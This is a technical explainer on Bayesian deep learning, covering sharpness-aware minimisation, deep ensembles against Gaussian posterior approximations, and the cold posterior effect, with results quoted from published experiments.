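Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for flat regions without using a distribution over weights. It minimises the highest loss within a distance r of the current weights. Each step computes the gradient and moves a distance r uphill, then computes the gradient at the new position and uses it to update the original weights. This takes two gradient calculations per step instead of one.

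A step of variational training has the same form, but computes the gradient at a random draw instead of at an approximate worst case. Ujváry and colleagues point out that in high dimensions nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its centre, which is σ√P for P weights that each have standard deviation σ. The worst loss within that distance is roughly an upper limit on the average loss over the Gaussian, so guarantees derived for SAM apply at least as well to variational training.

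Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, found a closer connection. They replaced the average loss in the variational objective with the tightest upper bound that meets a certain convexity requirement. With the Gaussian's width fixed, minimising the new objective over the mean gives the same solution as SAM, provided that SAM's worst case lies at the full distance r, which then plays the same role as the width. On this account, SAM learns the mean of a Gaussian and predicts with that mean alone.

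Random noise of the same size is less effective than SAM. On CIFAR-100, Ujváry and colleagues obtained 80.2% accuracy with SGD, 80.6% with random noise and 83.3% with SAM, using a wide convolutional network and roughly equal numbers of gradient calculations. On CIFAR-10, the three were within 0.3 percentage points of one another. Random noise is probably less effective because a random direction mostly misses the few directions in which the loss is steep. The noise was also very small, with a total length of about 0.05, compared with about 3 at the start of IVON's training on CIFAR-10 with a different network. Ujváry and colleagues had little computing power for tuning.

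They also tried learning the widths together with SAM's worst-case steps, but this did worse than SAM in all four of their experiments. The widths often grew until the approximation behind SAM's uphill step no longer held. They also tested a version of SAM that adapts its step to the size of each weight, as in the reply to the rescaling objection. It matched ordinary SAM on CIFAR-10 but reached 65.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.3% for ordinary SAM. A gap this large may be due to poor settings.

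Möllenhoff and Khan had more success with Bayesian SAM, which learns a width for each weight and averages predictions over 32 draws. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 76.5% for SGD, 78.7% for SAM and 80.2% for Bayesian SAM, and log loss was 0.98, 0.79 and 0.70 respectively. SAM, which predicts with a single network, therefore achieved more than half of Bayesian SAM's improvement over SGD on both measures.

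Bayesian SAM's lead was larger for a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100 without the usual random flips and crops. Accuracy was 55.8% for SGD, 58.6% for SAM and 62.6% for Bayesian SAM. Averaging over more draws consistently improved Bayesian SAM's results, so at least part of its advantage over SAM comes from averaging.

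## Does it help more to cover several peaks?

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starts and averages the predictions. This approximates the posterior with several point masses, usually at different peaks, while a Gaussian covers only the area around one peak. For image classifiers, an ensemble is usually more accurate than a Gaussian around a single network, but training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Putting a Gaussian around every member adds a smaller, less reliable gain.

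### Several points instead of one

With M trained networks w₁, …, w_M, the ensemble's prediction is

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, wₘ)

Covering several peaks by averaging the predictions of different networks helps only if the networks disagree. The log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the networks' average log loss, and the two are equal when every network gives the right label the same probability. If one network gives the right label a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.50, their average log loss is 0.36, but the averaged prediction has a log loss of 0.30.

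In the earlier example with peaks at 2 and −1, averaging the predictions at the two peaks gives "yes" a probability of 0.568, close to the exact 0.581. The expected log loss is 0.680, which matches that of the exact average to three decimal places. The better of the two single-peak Gaussians had an expected log loss of 0.944.

Points do worse on an input where the peaks agree. If the network's score on such an input followed N(2, 1) in both peaks, the two points would give "yes" a probability of 0.977 instead of the correct 0.921, which adds 0.04 to the expected log loss. Adding points from more peaks would not correct this if those peaks also agreed, but putting a Gaussian around each point would.

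### Why separate runs disagree more

Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, so runs from different starting points tend to end in different regions of low loss. A Gaussian around one trained network has to stay fairly narrow, because draws far from that network fall outside its region and lose accuracy.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) studied three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that weights saved at different times in one run gave similar predictions. Predictions differed much more between separate runs, whose final weights were almost at right angles to one another.

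They also sampled networks around a trained one in four ways, two of which used Gaussians fitted to the last steps of training. They measured each sampled network's accuracy and its disagreement with the original, which is the share of images the two networks labelled differently. They divided this share by the sampled network's error rate, since inaccurate networks disagree more easily. Samples around one network disagreed more only as they became less accurate. Separately trained networks disagreed more without losing accuracy, and their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

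The gap was also large on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on pictures of house numbers and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far predictions lie from their average. It was 0.384 for five separate training runs. For five draws from a Gaussian, it was 0.087 with a low-rank covariance and 0.034 with a diagonal one. These Gaussians may have been unusually narrow because, unlike in SWAG, the learning rate had fallen by the end of training and the weights were hardly moving.

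Separate peaks can be connected. Fort and colleagues traced a curved path of low loss between two trained networks. They found that accuracy stayed nearly constant along the path, while the predictions changed. This fits the earlier suggestion that good weights form long, winding valleys.

### Comparison with a near-exact answer

Wilson and Izmailov tested whether an ensemble comes closer than a Gaussian to the true Bayesian model average. They used a regression network with three hidden layers of ten units and 120 training points in separate clusters. The network was small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method whose draws approach the exact posterior. They combined 200 runs as the reference.

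An ensemble of 50 networks matched the reference fairly well, including its wide uncertainty between the clusters. A diagonal Gaussian learned by variational training was far too confident between the clusters. The ensemble's distance from the reference fell quickly as the number of networks increased, while the Gaussian's distance stayed about the same regardless of the number of draws.

This experiment measured closeness to a posterior, not accuracy on new data. Wilson and Izmailov generated the data with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both the weights and the noise, but the inference assumed 10 for the weights and 0.02 for the noise, so the reference was not necessarily the best available prediction. The result also depends on the example. In a similar regression in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021), ordinary ensembles failed to capture the uncertainty between clusters, while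 methods that push the members' predictions apart during training came closer to the reference.

### A Gaussian around each peak

Wilson and Izmailov then combined the two approaches in MultiSWAG, which fits a SWAG Gaussian in each of several independent training runs and averages the predictions of networks drawn from all the Gaussians. They compared it with deep ensembles given the same training budget, using CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. Prediction with ten SWAG Gaussians and 20 draws from each requires running 200 networks, compared with ten for an ensemble of ten.

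MultiSWAG had a clearly lower log loss than an ordinary ensemble on badly corrupted images. On mildly corrupted ones, it helped mainly when there were few training runs. MultiSWA, an ensemble of the Gaussians' centres, also beat the ordinary ensemble, with no extra computation in training or prediction. Part of MultiSWAG's gain therefore comes from better centres, as it did for IVON and a single SWAG Gaussian. MultiSWAG still had a lower log loss than MultiSWA, especially under heavy corruption, so the widths also contributed.

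They also varied the width of a network trained on CIFAR-100 with a fifth of the labels shuffled. With ordinary training, the test error rose and then fell again as the network grew. One SWAG Gaussian reduced the rise and MultiSWAG removed it. This test did not include an ordinary ensemble, so it does not show whether the Gaussians were needed.

An option that takes less computation is to put a last-layer Laplace approximation around each member of the ensemble. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the networks were less confident on unfamiliar images, in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. The first two columns of results give the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a random familiar one. The last column gives the time taken to predict the CIFAR-10 test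 set on one graphics card.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 images | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91.7% | 90.0% | 1.2 s |
| One network with SWAG | 91.6% | 88.2% | 21.9 s |
| One network with Laplace | 93.6% | 90.8% | 1.1 s |
| Ensemble of five | 95.4% | 91.3% | 3.8 s |
| Five with SWAG (MultiSWAG) | 95.6% | 91.1% | 114.5 s |
| Five with Laplace | 96.2% | 92.0% | 4.0 s |

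Going from one network to five helped more here than putting a Gaussian around one. Adding Laplace Gaussians to the ensemble improved results by a further 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, with almost no extra prediction time. MultiSWAG took 30 times as long as the ensemble and did no better overall. Fitting the Gaussians to five trained networks took about two and a half minutes with Laplace and nearly two hours with SWAG.

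On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, capturing the width of one peak helped more than covering several peaks. A single network with a Laplace Gaussian had better log loss and calibration error than an ensemble of ten networks and needed about a tenth as much training, although the ensemble was more accurate. But Eschenhagen and colleagues chose the Gaussian's width using 2,000 images from the test set and did not similarly adjust the ensemble, for example by temperature scaling. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, adding Gaussians to an ensemble of three networks barely changed the log loss. It improved calibration under severe corruption but worsened it under mild corruption.

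*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison on data with realistic shifts, including animal photographs from new cameras and satellite images from later years. With convolutional networks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than any single Gaussian by a wide margin. Replacing each member's point estimate with a Gaussian or a similar approximation helped only a little. MultiSWAG was more overconfident than the plain ensemble on the image classification tasks, although SWAG improved the calibration of a single network.

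Whether covering several peaks is worthwhile depends on the available computing resources. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that training, memory and storage requirements grow in proportion to the number of networks, and that the gains diminish beyond about five. Wilson and Izmailov accept that a method covering one peak may be preferable when computation is limited. Someone with enough compute for only one training run cannot train an ensemble, but can add a last-layer Gaussian with little extra computation. Someone with enough for five runs could instead train one larger network, but none of these experiments compared that option with an ensemble using the same total compute.

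### Fine-tuned language models

Ensembles lost their advantage when Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments and to predict star ratings from product reviews. They were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. The most accurate methods used variational training to learn a Gaussian over the last layer. This result favours a Gaussian over both single models and ensembles, though an early version of IVON was significantly less accurate than the older Bayes by Backprop.

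Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because every member started from the same pre-trained weights and ended in the same peak. This can't be the whole explanation, since their image ensembles also started from shared pre-trained weights, with only the last layers different, and trained for a similar number of steps, yet did much better than single networks. The cause may be specific to these tasks or to DistilBERT, the only language model they tested.

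The question matters for larger models because fine-tuning needs fewer resources than any other way of building an ensemble of them. With LoRA, the members share the frozen weights. For the layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights described earlier, five sets of rank-8 matrices add only 2% to the storage, although training and prediction still take about five times as much compute as for one member. But LoRA members normally begin as the same function, so if a shared start does keep networks in one peak, it probably keeps LoRA members in one too.

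### Are ensembles Bayesian?

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" (2017) introduced deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, and many later papers described them the same way. The success of ensembles counts against Bayesian methods if that description is right, but in favour of Bayesian methods if ensembles approximate the Bayesian model average.

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, defend the second view. Every Bayesian method for large networks is approximate, so they think the only sensible question is how close each one comes to the exact predictive distribution. They treat the model average as an integral to estimate from perhaps 10 to 100 settings of the weights. Random draws from the posterior are a poor choice for so small a sample, because some will be redundant. Settings should instead come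 from regions that hold a lot of probability and give different predictions, which is roughly what retraining from new starting weights achieves.

An objection comes from *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002), which predates deep ensembles. It distinguishes Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one hypothesis is right but unknown, from model combination, which creates a richer hypothesis that none of the models could express alone.

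Minka's example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. The hypotheses are the individual circles, so all three are wrong, but a majority vote among them is always right. Bayesian averaging starts near an equal vote and then shifts weight towards whichever circle fits slightly better. Its accuracy therefore falls as the data grow. Even if two hypotheses have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, the second eventually gets all the weight.

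Wilson and Izmailov accept the distinction between model averaging and model combination, but they classify deep ensembles as averaging. All the members have the same design, and each is trained separately to fit the data. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on one solution, and they argue that every member will then reach that solution too, leaving nothing to combine.

That describes a limit, and real networks may be far from it. The fifty ImageNet classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained on about a million photographs still often disagreed. When an ensemble's members disagree, their average can be a function that no single member could compute, as with the vote among the circles. An ensemble could therefore gain from combining its members as well as from accounting for uncertainty about the weights, and a better test score doesn't show how much each contributed.

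Another objection is that an ensemble gives each member equal weight instead of weighting it by posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov reply that separate runs reach similar losses in regions of similar shape, so the correct weights should be nearly equal. Eschenhagen and colleagues found some support for this when they used the Laplace approximation to estimate the evidence for each member and the estimates hardly differed.

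Adding more networks does not make an ensemble converge to the posterior. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* adds a force between members to guarantee convergence. Wilson and Izmailov point out that the Laplace approximation and variational Gaussians don't converge to the posterior with more draws either, yet people call them Bayesian. This is a good objection to the double standard, but it doesn't show that an ensemble approximates the posterior well.

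Others have looked for a formal connection between deep ensembles and Bayesian inference. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) describes both kinds of method as moving a whole distribution over weights downhill on an objective. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) goes further, arguing that an ensemble computes an exact Bayesian average under a prior learned from the data.

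The proof starts from p(D), the likelihood averaged over the prior. If any prior is allowed, p(D) is highest when the prior puts all its probability on weights that reach the maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the same for all those weights, so Bayes' rule gives a posterior equal to the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the maximum is such a posterior, so averaging its members' predictions gives the exact Bayesian average.

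The same proof applies to a single network. A point mass on any single maximum is an equally good learned prior, and predicting with that network is also an exact Bayesian average, so the result can't by itself explain why five networks predict better than one. A prior chosen this way also doesn't express any belief held before seeing the data, as many Bayesians would require.

Wilson and Izmailov propose the more useful test of how closely a method matches the exact predictive distribution. By this test, whether an ensemble does better than a single Gaussian depends on how the Gaussian is fitted. They report that on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ensembles match the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo much better than a diagonal Gaussian from standard variational training does. Seligmann and colleagues used the same Monte Carlo samples and found that a single Gaussian from SWAG or from the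 early version of IVON came closer than an ensemble, and that mixtures of these Gaussians came closer still. The samples are an imperfect reference, because separate Monte Carlo runs disagreed with one another, but they don't support the idea that an ensemble always approximates the Bayesian average better than one Gaussian.

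## Why does shrinking the posterior often improve predictions?

Lowering a parameter called the temperature gradually shrinks the Bayesian posterior over weights to a point mass. If the posterior were right, this should make predictions worse. In neural networks it often makes them better, which is known as the cold posterior effect. The effect seems to favour ordinary training, but how strongly depends on its cause. Some likely causes are errors in the model or in the approximation that a narrower distribution happens to offset.

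### From the posterior to a point

The temperature T enters Bayes' rule as an exponent:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Below 1 the posterior is "cold", meaning more concentrated on the most probable weights, and above 1 it is "warm". If a setting of the weights has half the density of the highest peak at T = 1, it has (½)¹⁰ of the peak's density, or about a thousandth, at T = 0.1, and about 10⁻³⁰ at T = 0.01. As T falls to 0, the posterior approaches a point mass at the MAP estimate.

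Near a peak where the total loss has curvature h, the cold posterior is roughly a Gaussian with variance T/h. For the network that classifies fruit by colour alone, the Laplace approximation had a variance of 1.81 and gave a red fruit a probability of 0.756 of being an apple. At T = 0.1, the variance falls to 0.181 and the probability rises to 0.807. At T = 0.01, the probability is 0.814, almost the same as the 0.815 from the point estimate.

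### Cooling everything or only the likelihood

Many researchers apply the exponent to the likelihood alone and leave the prior as it is:

p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)

In variational learning, reweighting only the likelihood amounts to multiplying the KL term of the objective by T. This also narrows the posterior, but it moves the peak because the data count for more relative to the prior. In the colour network at T = 0.1, cooling the whole posterior leaves the peak at 1.48, while reweighting the likelihood moves it to 3.18. The predicted probability of "apple" for a red fruit, using the weight at the peak, then rises from 0.815 to 0.960. As T falls to 0, the peak moves towards the weights that fit the data best regardless of the prior, which for this network are infinitely large.

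Aitchison (2020) points out in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that, with a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole posterior is closely related to reweighting only the likelihood. Raising a Gaussian with variance s² to the power 1/T gives a Gaussian with variance Ts². Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.01 with a prior standard deviation of 1 is therefore the same as reweighting only the likelihood, by the same power, with a prior standard deviation of 0.1.

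IVON's λ setting also controls the temperature. If the weight decay is fixed, raising λ above the number of training examples N cools the whole posterior to T = N/λ. The narrow Gaussian in Chen's experiments on sound recordings corresponds to T ≈ 0.0008.

### The experiment that raised the question

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested the effect of temperature without assuming a Gaussian posterior. They used a sampler that works like SGD with momentum but adds random noise at every step, with more noise at higher temperatures. Their main network was a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The sampler made 1,500 passes through the data, and they averaged the predictions of 27 networks saved along the way.

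At T = 1 the average was 88.2% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained by SGD. Temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy and log loss, and cold posteriors were also better calibrated. On a second task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 82.0% at T = 1, and the best results came at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

These results are evidence against the Bayesian posterior as Wenzel and colleagues set it up, but not against averaging. Even at T = 0.0001, the average over saved networks predicted CIFAR-10 labels better than the single SGD network. The sampler repeatedly raised and lowered its step size, which let it move some distance between saved networks. At very low temperatures, the result is probably more like a small ensemble of points than a single point.

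Wenzel and colleagues also found that low temperatures were already common in the literature, often with little comment. Osawa and colleagues, for example, had multiplied the KL term by a factor between 1/10 and 1/5 in their work with VOGN. Another paper used a low temperature because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

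A faulty sampler could have produced the effect, so they tested theirs. On artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, where T = 1 must be best on average, T = 1 did perform best with their sampler, and the sampler's results closely matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This check used networks with only ten units per layer, so it is weaker evidence about the ResNet-20. For that network, they estimated that averaging infinitely many samples at T = 1 would lower the log loss only from 0.358 to 0.341, which is still worse than at low temperatures. Changing the batch size, which changes the noise in the gradients, did not remove the effect either.

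### Labels that people agreed on

Aitchison argues that shrinking the posterior helps because the usual likelihood doesn't account for how people assemble datasets such as CIFAR-10, leaving out ambiguous pictures. In Aitchison's simplified model, S people label each picture independently, and the dataset keeps it only if they all agree. If the network assigns probability p to a label, all S people choose that label with probability pˢ. The likelihood is therefore raised to the power S, which is the same as reweighting it at a temperature of 1/S.

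If three people independently label a picture, each saying "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, all three say "cat" with probability 0.729 and all three say "dog" with probability 0.001. They disagree with probability 0.27, in which case the picture is dropped.

Wilson and Izmailov had earlier suggested that a cold posterior is simply an ordinary posterior under a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues replied that probabilities raised to a power no longer add up to one, and that rescaling them to fix this changes the posterior. One could assign the missing probability to an extra outcome, but they considered it "entirely non-Bayesian" to add an outcome that can't happen. Aitchison's model helps with this difficulty because its extra outcome, disagreement among the labellers, does happen. The match with ordinary practice is still only approximate, because a full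 calculation would also have to include the dropped pictures, which nobody has.

Aitchison tested the idea on galaxy photographs, each labelled by about 50 volunteers. One dataset had 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and another had the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Each provided 2,500 training examples. Cooling reduced the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies but by only about 20% on the random ones. This is good evidence that curation strengthens the effect, though it leaves the smaller effect on the random galaxies unexplained.

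Another test used 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each labelled by about 50 people. Training on all the labels instead of one per picture almost removed the benefit of shrinking the posterior. But 50 labels that mostly agree multiply the log-likelihood by nearly 50, which is close to setting T = 0.02 in advance, so this result would follow under almost any explanation of the benefit. Aitchison accepts the similarity and replies that a Bayesian should use all the available labels.

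When Aitchison replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with wrong ones, the benefit of cooling faded and then reversed. This is consistent with the theory, because a curated dataset has few wrong labels. It is also consistent with any other account in which cooling helps by making the network fit its training labels more closely, because a close fit does harm when many labels are wrong.

Aitchison also found a strong effect in ordinary MAP training, where there is no distribution to narrow. Cooling the whole posterior can't change the MAP estimate, because dividing the total loss by T leaves its minimum in the same place. The gain must have come from reweighting the likelihood against the prior. Such improvements are evidence for a weaker penalty on the weights, but they don't show whether a point estimate is better than a Gaussian approximation.

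### Altered copies of the training images

Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped and cropped versions of each picture, a practice called data augmentation. The standard calculation averages the log-likelihood over these versions, so each picture counts once however many versions the network sees. If the extra versions provide extra information, this undercounts the data, and a lower temperature compensates. The VOGN work used factors of 5 and 10 for this reason. The theory is not settled. Wenzel and colleagues analysed augmentation as a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a larger model and concluded that the count should stay at one per picture.

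Wenzel and colleagues also retrained their ResNet-20 without augmentation and without batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. Lowering the temperature then no longer improved log loss, which was about 0.39 at both T = 1 and T = 0.019. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 87.1% at T = 1 to a best of 87.8% at T = 0.019. They called the result "slightly inconclusive" and pointed out that their film-review network used neither practice but still did better at low temperatures.

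A later study using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which the next section describes, attributed the effect in its experiments largely to data augmentation. But Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect can persist when the likelihood accounts for augmentation in a principled way. Augmentation probably explains much of the effect in image classifiers, but it can't explain the effect in models trained without it.

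### Priors that do not fit

A prior that favours bad networks would also make the posterior predict badly. Wenzel and colleagues gave each weight a standard normal prior and drew networks from it. Each network assigned nearly all the training images to a few classes, so the prior does not reflect anyone's actual beliefs. The cold posterior effect remained at every prior width they tried.

The shape of the prior could matter as well as its width. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) examined the weights that SGD produces. In fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than in a Gaussian distribution, and in convolutional networks, neighbouring weights in a filter were correlated. Priors with these features gave better classification than the usual Gaussian. The better prior also reduced the cold posterior effect in fully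 connected networks, but slightly increased it in ResNets. This suggests that bad priors are not the main cause of the effect in every architecture.

Reinforcement learning provides a case without data augmentation. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (*Priors Matter*, 2025) studied networks that estimate the total future reward of each possible action in simple video games. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, including in the game for which they had tuned the settings at T = 1. This happened even though uncertainty should be especially useful here, because a program can use it to decide which actions to explore. On a task designed to require exploration, an ensemble of MAP estimates did better than samples from the posterior.

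van der Vaart and colleagues found faults in both the prior and the likelihood. Trained weights followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, more closely than a Gaussian, and a Laplace prior improved performance. The usual likelihood assumes that errors in the reward estimates follow a Gaussian, and statistical tests often rejected that assumption.

### Too much spread to fit the data

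Underfitting may connect several of these causes. A posterior underfits when networks drawn from it fit even the training data worse than they should. Cooling always lowers the average total loss of the drawn networks, because

dE[L]/dT = Var[L]/T²

where L is the total loss including the penalty, and a variance is never negative.

The effect grows with the number of weights. If the posterior over d weights is Gaussian, the average total loss of a draw exceeds the minimum by dT/2 nats. For the network of 272,000 weights in the IVON experiments, this is 136,000 nats at T = 1, or 2.7 nats for each of the 50,000 training images. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats per image. The part of the excess that comes from directions the data hardly constrain adds to the penalty and does not harm the fit, and the true posterior is not Gaussian. But the calculation shows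 how a correctly derived posterior can still consist mostly of networks that fit poorly. At T = 0.1 the excess is a tenth as large.

Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, cite a paper whose title makes a strong version of the claim, "If there is no underfitting, there is no cold posterior effect". Wenzel and colleagues found that the best temperature fell when they made fully connected networks deeper or wider, which fits this view. Underfitting is compatible with the other explanations, because either a likelihood that understates how reliable the labels are or a prior that favours bad functions could cause it.

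### Repairing a poor approximation

The effect can also arise when the prior and the likelihood are both correct. A diagonal Gaussian tends to overstate the uncertainty of predictions for inputs like the training data, as an earlier section explained, and cooling can correct this. In linear regression, Odgers and colleagues prove that fitting a diagonal Gaussian to the cold posterior instead of the exact one leaves its mean unchanged and multiplies its variances by T. This is because cooling divides the inverse covariance of the exact posterior by T, and each variance of the diagonal Gaussian is one over a diagonal entry of that matrix.

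In the regression with 1,000 weights and one observation, the diagonal Gaussian gave the familiar input a variance of 500 instead of 1. Setting T = 0.002 therefore reduces that variance to the correct value. The table gives the divergence of the approximate prediction from the exact one, both including noise, for the familiar input and for the unfamiliar input with half its entries +1 and half −1.

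| Temperature | Familiar input (nats) | Unfamiliar input (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 80 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 247 |
| 0 (point) | 0.15 | 497 |

For the familiar input, a Gaussian at the right low temperature predicts better than both the full-width Gaussian and the point mass. Its advantage over the point mass is small, and setting the temperature too high harms the prediction far more than setting it too low. For the unfamiliar input, every reduction in temperature makes the prediction worse.

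Odgers and colleagues found a similar pattern in regression on several real datasets, using models with 500 weights for which they could calculate the exact posterior. The temperature that brought the diagonal Gaussian's predictions closest to the exact ones was always below 1 on inputs like the training data. It was always higher on unfamiliar inputs, and often above 1. Choosing the temperature on ordinary held-out data may therefore remove the protection against unfamiliar inputs that is one reason for using a Gaussian.

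This can't explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, who did not use a diagonal Gaussian. But it is a likely cause wherever variational learning needs a low temperature. If this is the cause, the low temperature is evidence against the diagonal Gaussian rather than the posterior.

### When the temperature stops mattering

In many statistical models, the choice of temperature makes almost no difference to predictions. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) studies posteriors in which the exponent applies only to the likelihood. If we estimate the mean of a normal variable with variance 1 from n observations, using a flat prior, the predictive variance for the next observation is 1 + T/n. With 100 observations, this is 1.01 at T = 1, 1.001 at T = 0.1 and 1 for a point mass, so the three predictions are almost identical.

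McLatchie and colleagues prove that this holds much more widely. If the posterior concentrates around one setting of the weights as data accumulate, then for any fixed range of temperatures above zero, the predictions all approach those of the best-fitting point. With enough data, the posterior and the point therefore predict equally well, and tuning the temperature doesn't improve predictions, even if the model is wrong.

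The temperature can matter when the sample is small. If three tosses of a coin all come up tails, the best-fitting point gives heads a probability of zero, and its log loss is infinite if heads later appears. With a sensible prior, any temperature above zero avoids this. In simulations of this kind, the temperature still mattered for some datasets with 100 observations.

McLatchie and colleagues say that their conditions are "never met in Bayesian neural networks", where many settings of the weights give the same predictions. They nevertheless suggest that the cold posterior effect is an example of the same phenomenon. This seems doubtful for temperatures between 1 and 0.1, where their theorem describes a flat curve but the ResNet-20's accuracy rose as the temperature fell. The theorem may help explain why performance changes so little at very low temperatures. Even with 50,000 training images,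 the ResNet-20 was evidently far from the conditions under which the posterior and a single setting of the weights give nearly the same predictions.

### The comparison of November 2026

Most of the evidence on priors came from samplers that are too slow for routine use. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested how temperature and prior affect more practical methods. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they combined seven methods with temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth and up to four priors: Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t. The baseline was ordinary SGD with weight decay.

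Three of the methods use a Gaussian: Bayes by Backprop, IVON, and a Laplace approximation that uses a diagonal covariance and the linear expansion of the network. The other four are particle methods, which train several networks together and push them apart so that they don't all settle on the same solution. Two do this by pushing apart the weights and two by pushing apart the predictions.

The choice among the four priors made little difference. Cheng and colleagues tried only simple priors with fixed widths, so they do not conclude that priors are unimportant. The approximations' errors may have been large enough to hide the prior's influence, which could explain the contrast with the sampler results.

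The choice of method mattered much more. Bayes by Backprop and IVON showed a marked cold posterior effect on all three datasets. The Laplace approximation was also sensitive to temperature, though less consistently. Temperature affected the particle methods much less, and it hardly affected those that push the weights apart.

Bayes by Backprop and IVON also had the worst results overall, even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation was only slightly more accurate, and it had a good log loss but was poorly calibrated. The particle methods often matched or beat SGD on all the measures. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to choose the method first, then tune the temperature on held-out data, and consider the prior last.

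These results conflict with those of Shen and colleagues, who found IVON at least as accurate as SGD on most image tasks. The temperature range may help explain why. At a temperature of one ten-millionth, each of the Gaussian's widths is about 3,000 times smaller than at T = 1, so the Gaussian is practically a point. If IVON still did worse than SGD there, it must have found worse weights, since excess width can't explain the difference.

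Cooling may have contributed to that, because IVON's curvature estimates become noisier as the Gaussian narrows. At one ten-millionth of the temperature, the single estimate of 20 in the earlier worked step would become about 60,000. Very cold IVON therefore differs from ordinary training, and its results at the lowest temperatures are a poor guide to how well a point estimate would perform.

Tuning is another likely reason. Cheng and colleagues had a small budget and searched only over the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size, with two learning rates for IVON. They did not tune the starting curvature, which can ruin IVON's accuracy if it is too low. IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation, which the standard ResNet-18 contains, and they do not mention replacing it. They chose settings by accuracy, which may have worsened log loss and calibration for every method.

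The experiment left out data augmentation so that the effects of augmentation could not be confused with those of the method and the prior. This makes it a cleaner test of the cold posterior effect, which evidently does not need augmentation. Leaving out augmentation also makes the networks less like those people normally train on CIFAR-10, so the ranking of methods might change under ordinary conditions.

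The particle methods also used more computation than the single SGD network, because each particle is a whole network, and their gains may be the usual gains of an ensemble. Fortuin helped invent the repulsive ensembles that Cheng and colleagues particularly recommend. The comparison is good evidence that practical Gaussian methods often need a temperature below 1, and that someone with a limited tuning budget can easily get worse results from IVON than from SGD, but it is weaker evidence about what a well-tuned Gaussian can do.

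## Would the exact posterior generalise better than ordinary training?

If the prior and the likelihood correctly describe how the data arise, no method has a lower expected log loss than the exact Bayesian model average. Nobody knows how closely neural networks meet that condition, so comparing the exact posterior with ordinary training requires an experiment. In the best-known one, a near-exact posterior was six percentage points more accurate on ordinary test images than a single network trained by SGD, but no more accurate on corrupted images.

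### What the theory guarantees

Suppose that the true weights are a random draw from the prior, and that the training data D and a new outcome y follow the likelihood for those weights. A forecaster sees D and a new input x and gives each outcome a probability q(y). Given what the forecaster knows, the chance of y is exactly the model average, p(y | x, D), because the posterior gives the correct chance that each setting of the weights produced D. The forecaster's expected log loss is therefore

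−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y) = −Σ p(y | x, D) log p(y | x, D) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p in the last term is the model average. The term before the plus sign doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals the model average, so the average has the lowest expected log loss. Any other prediction loses more by exactly its divergence from the average. In the fruit example, keeping only A or only B costs an extra 1.3 nats on the red, long fruit. Choosing the label that the average makes most probable also gives the highest expected accuracy.

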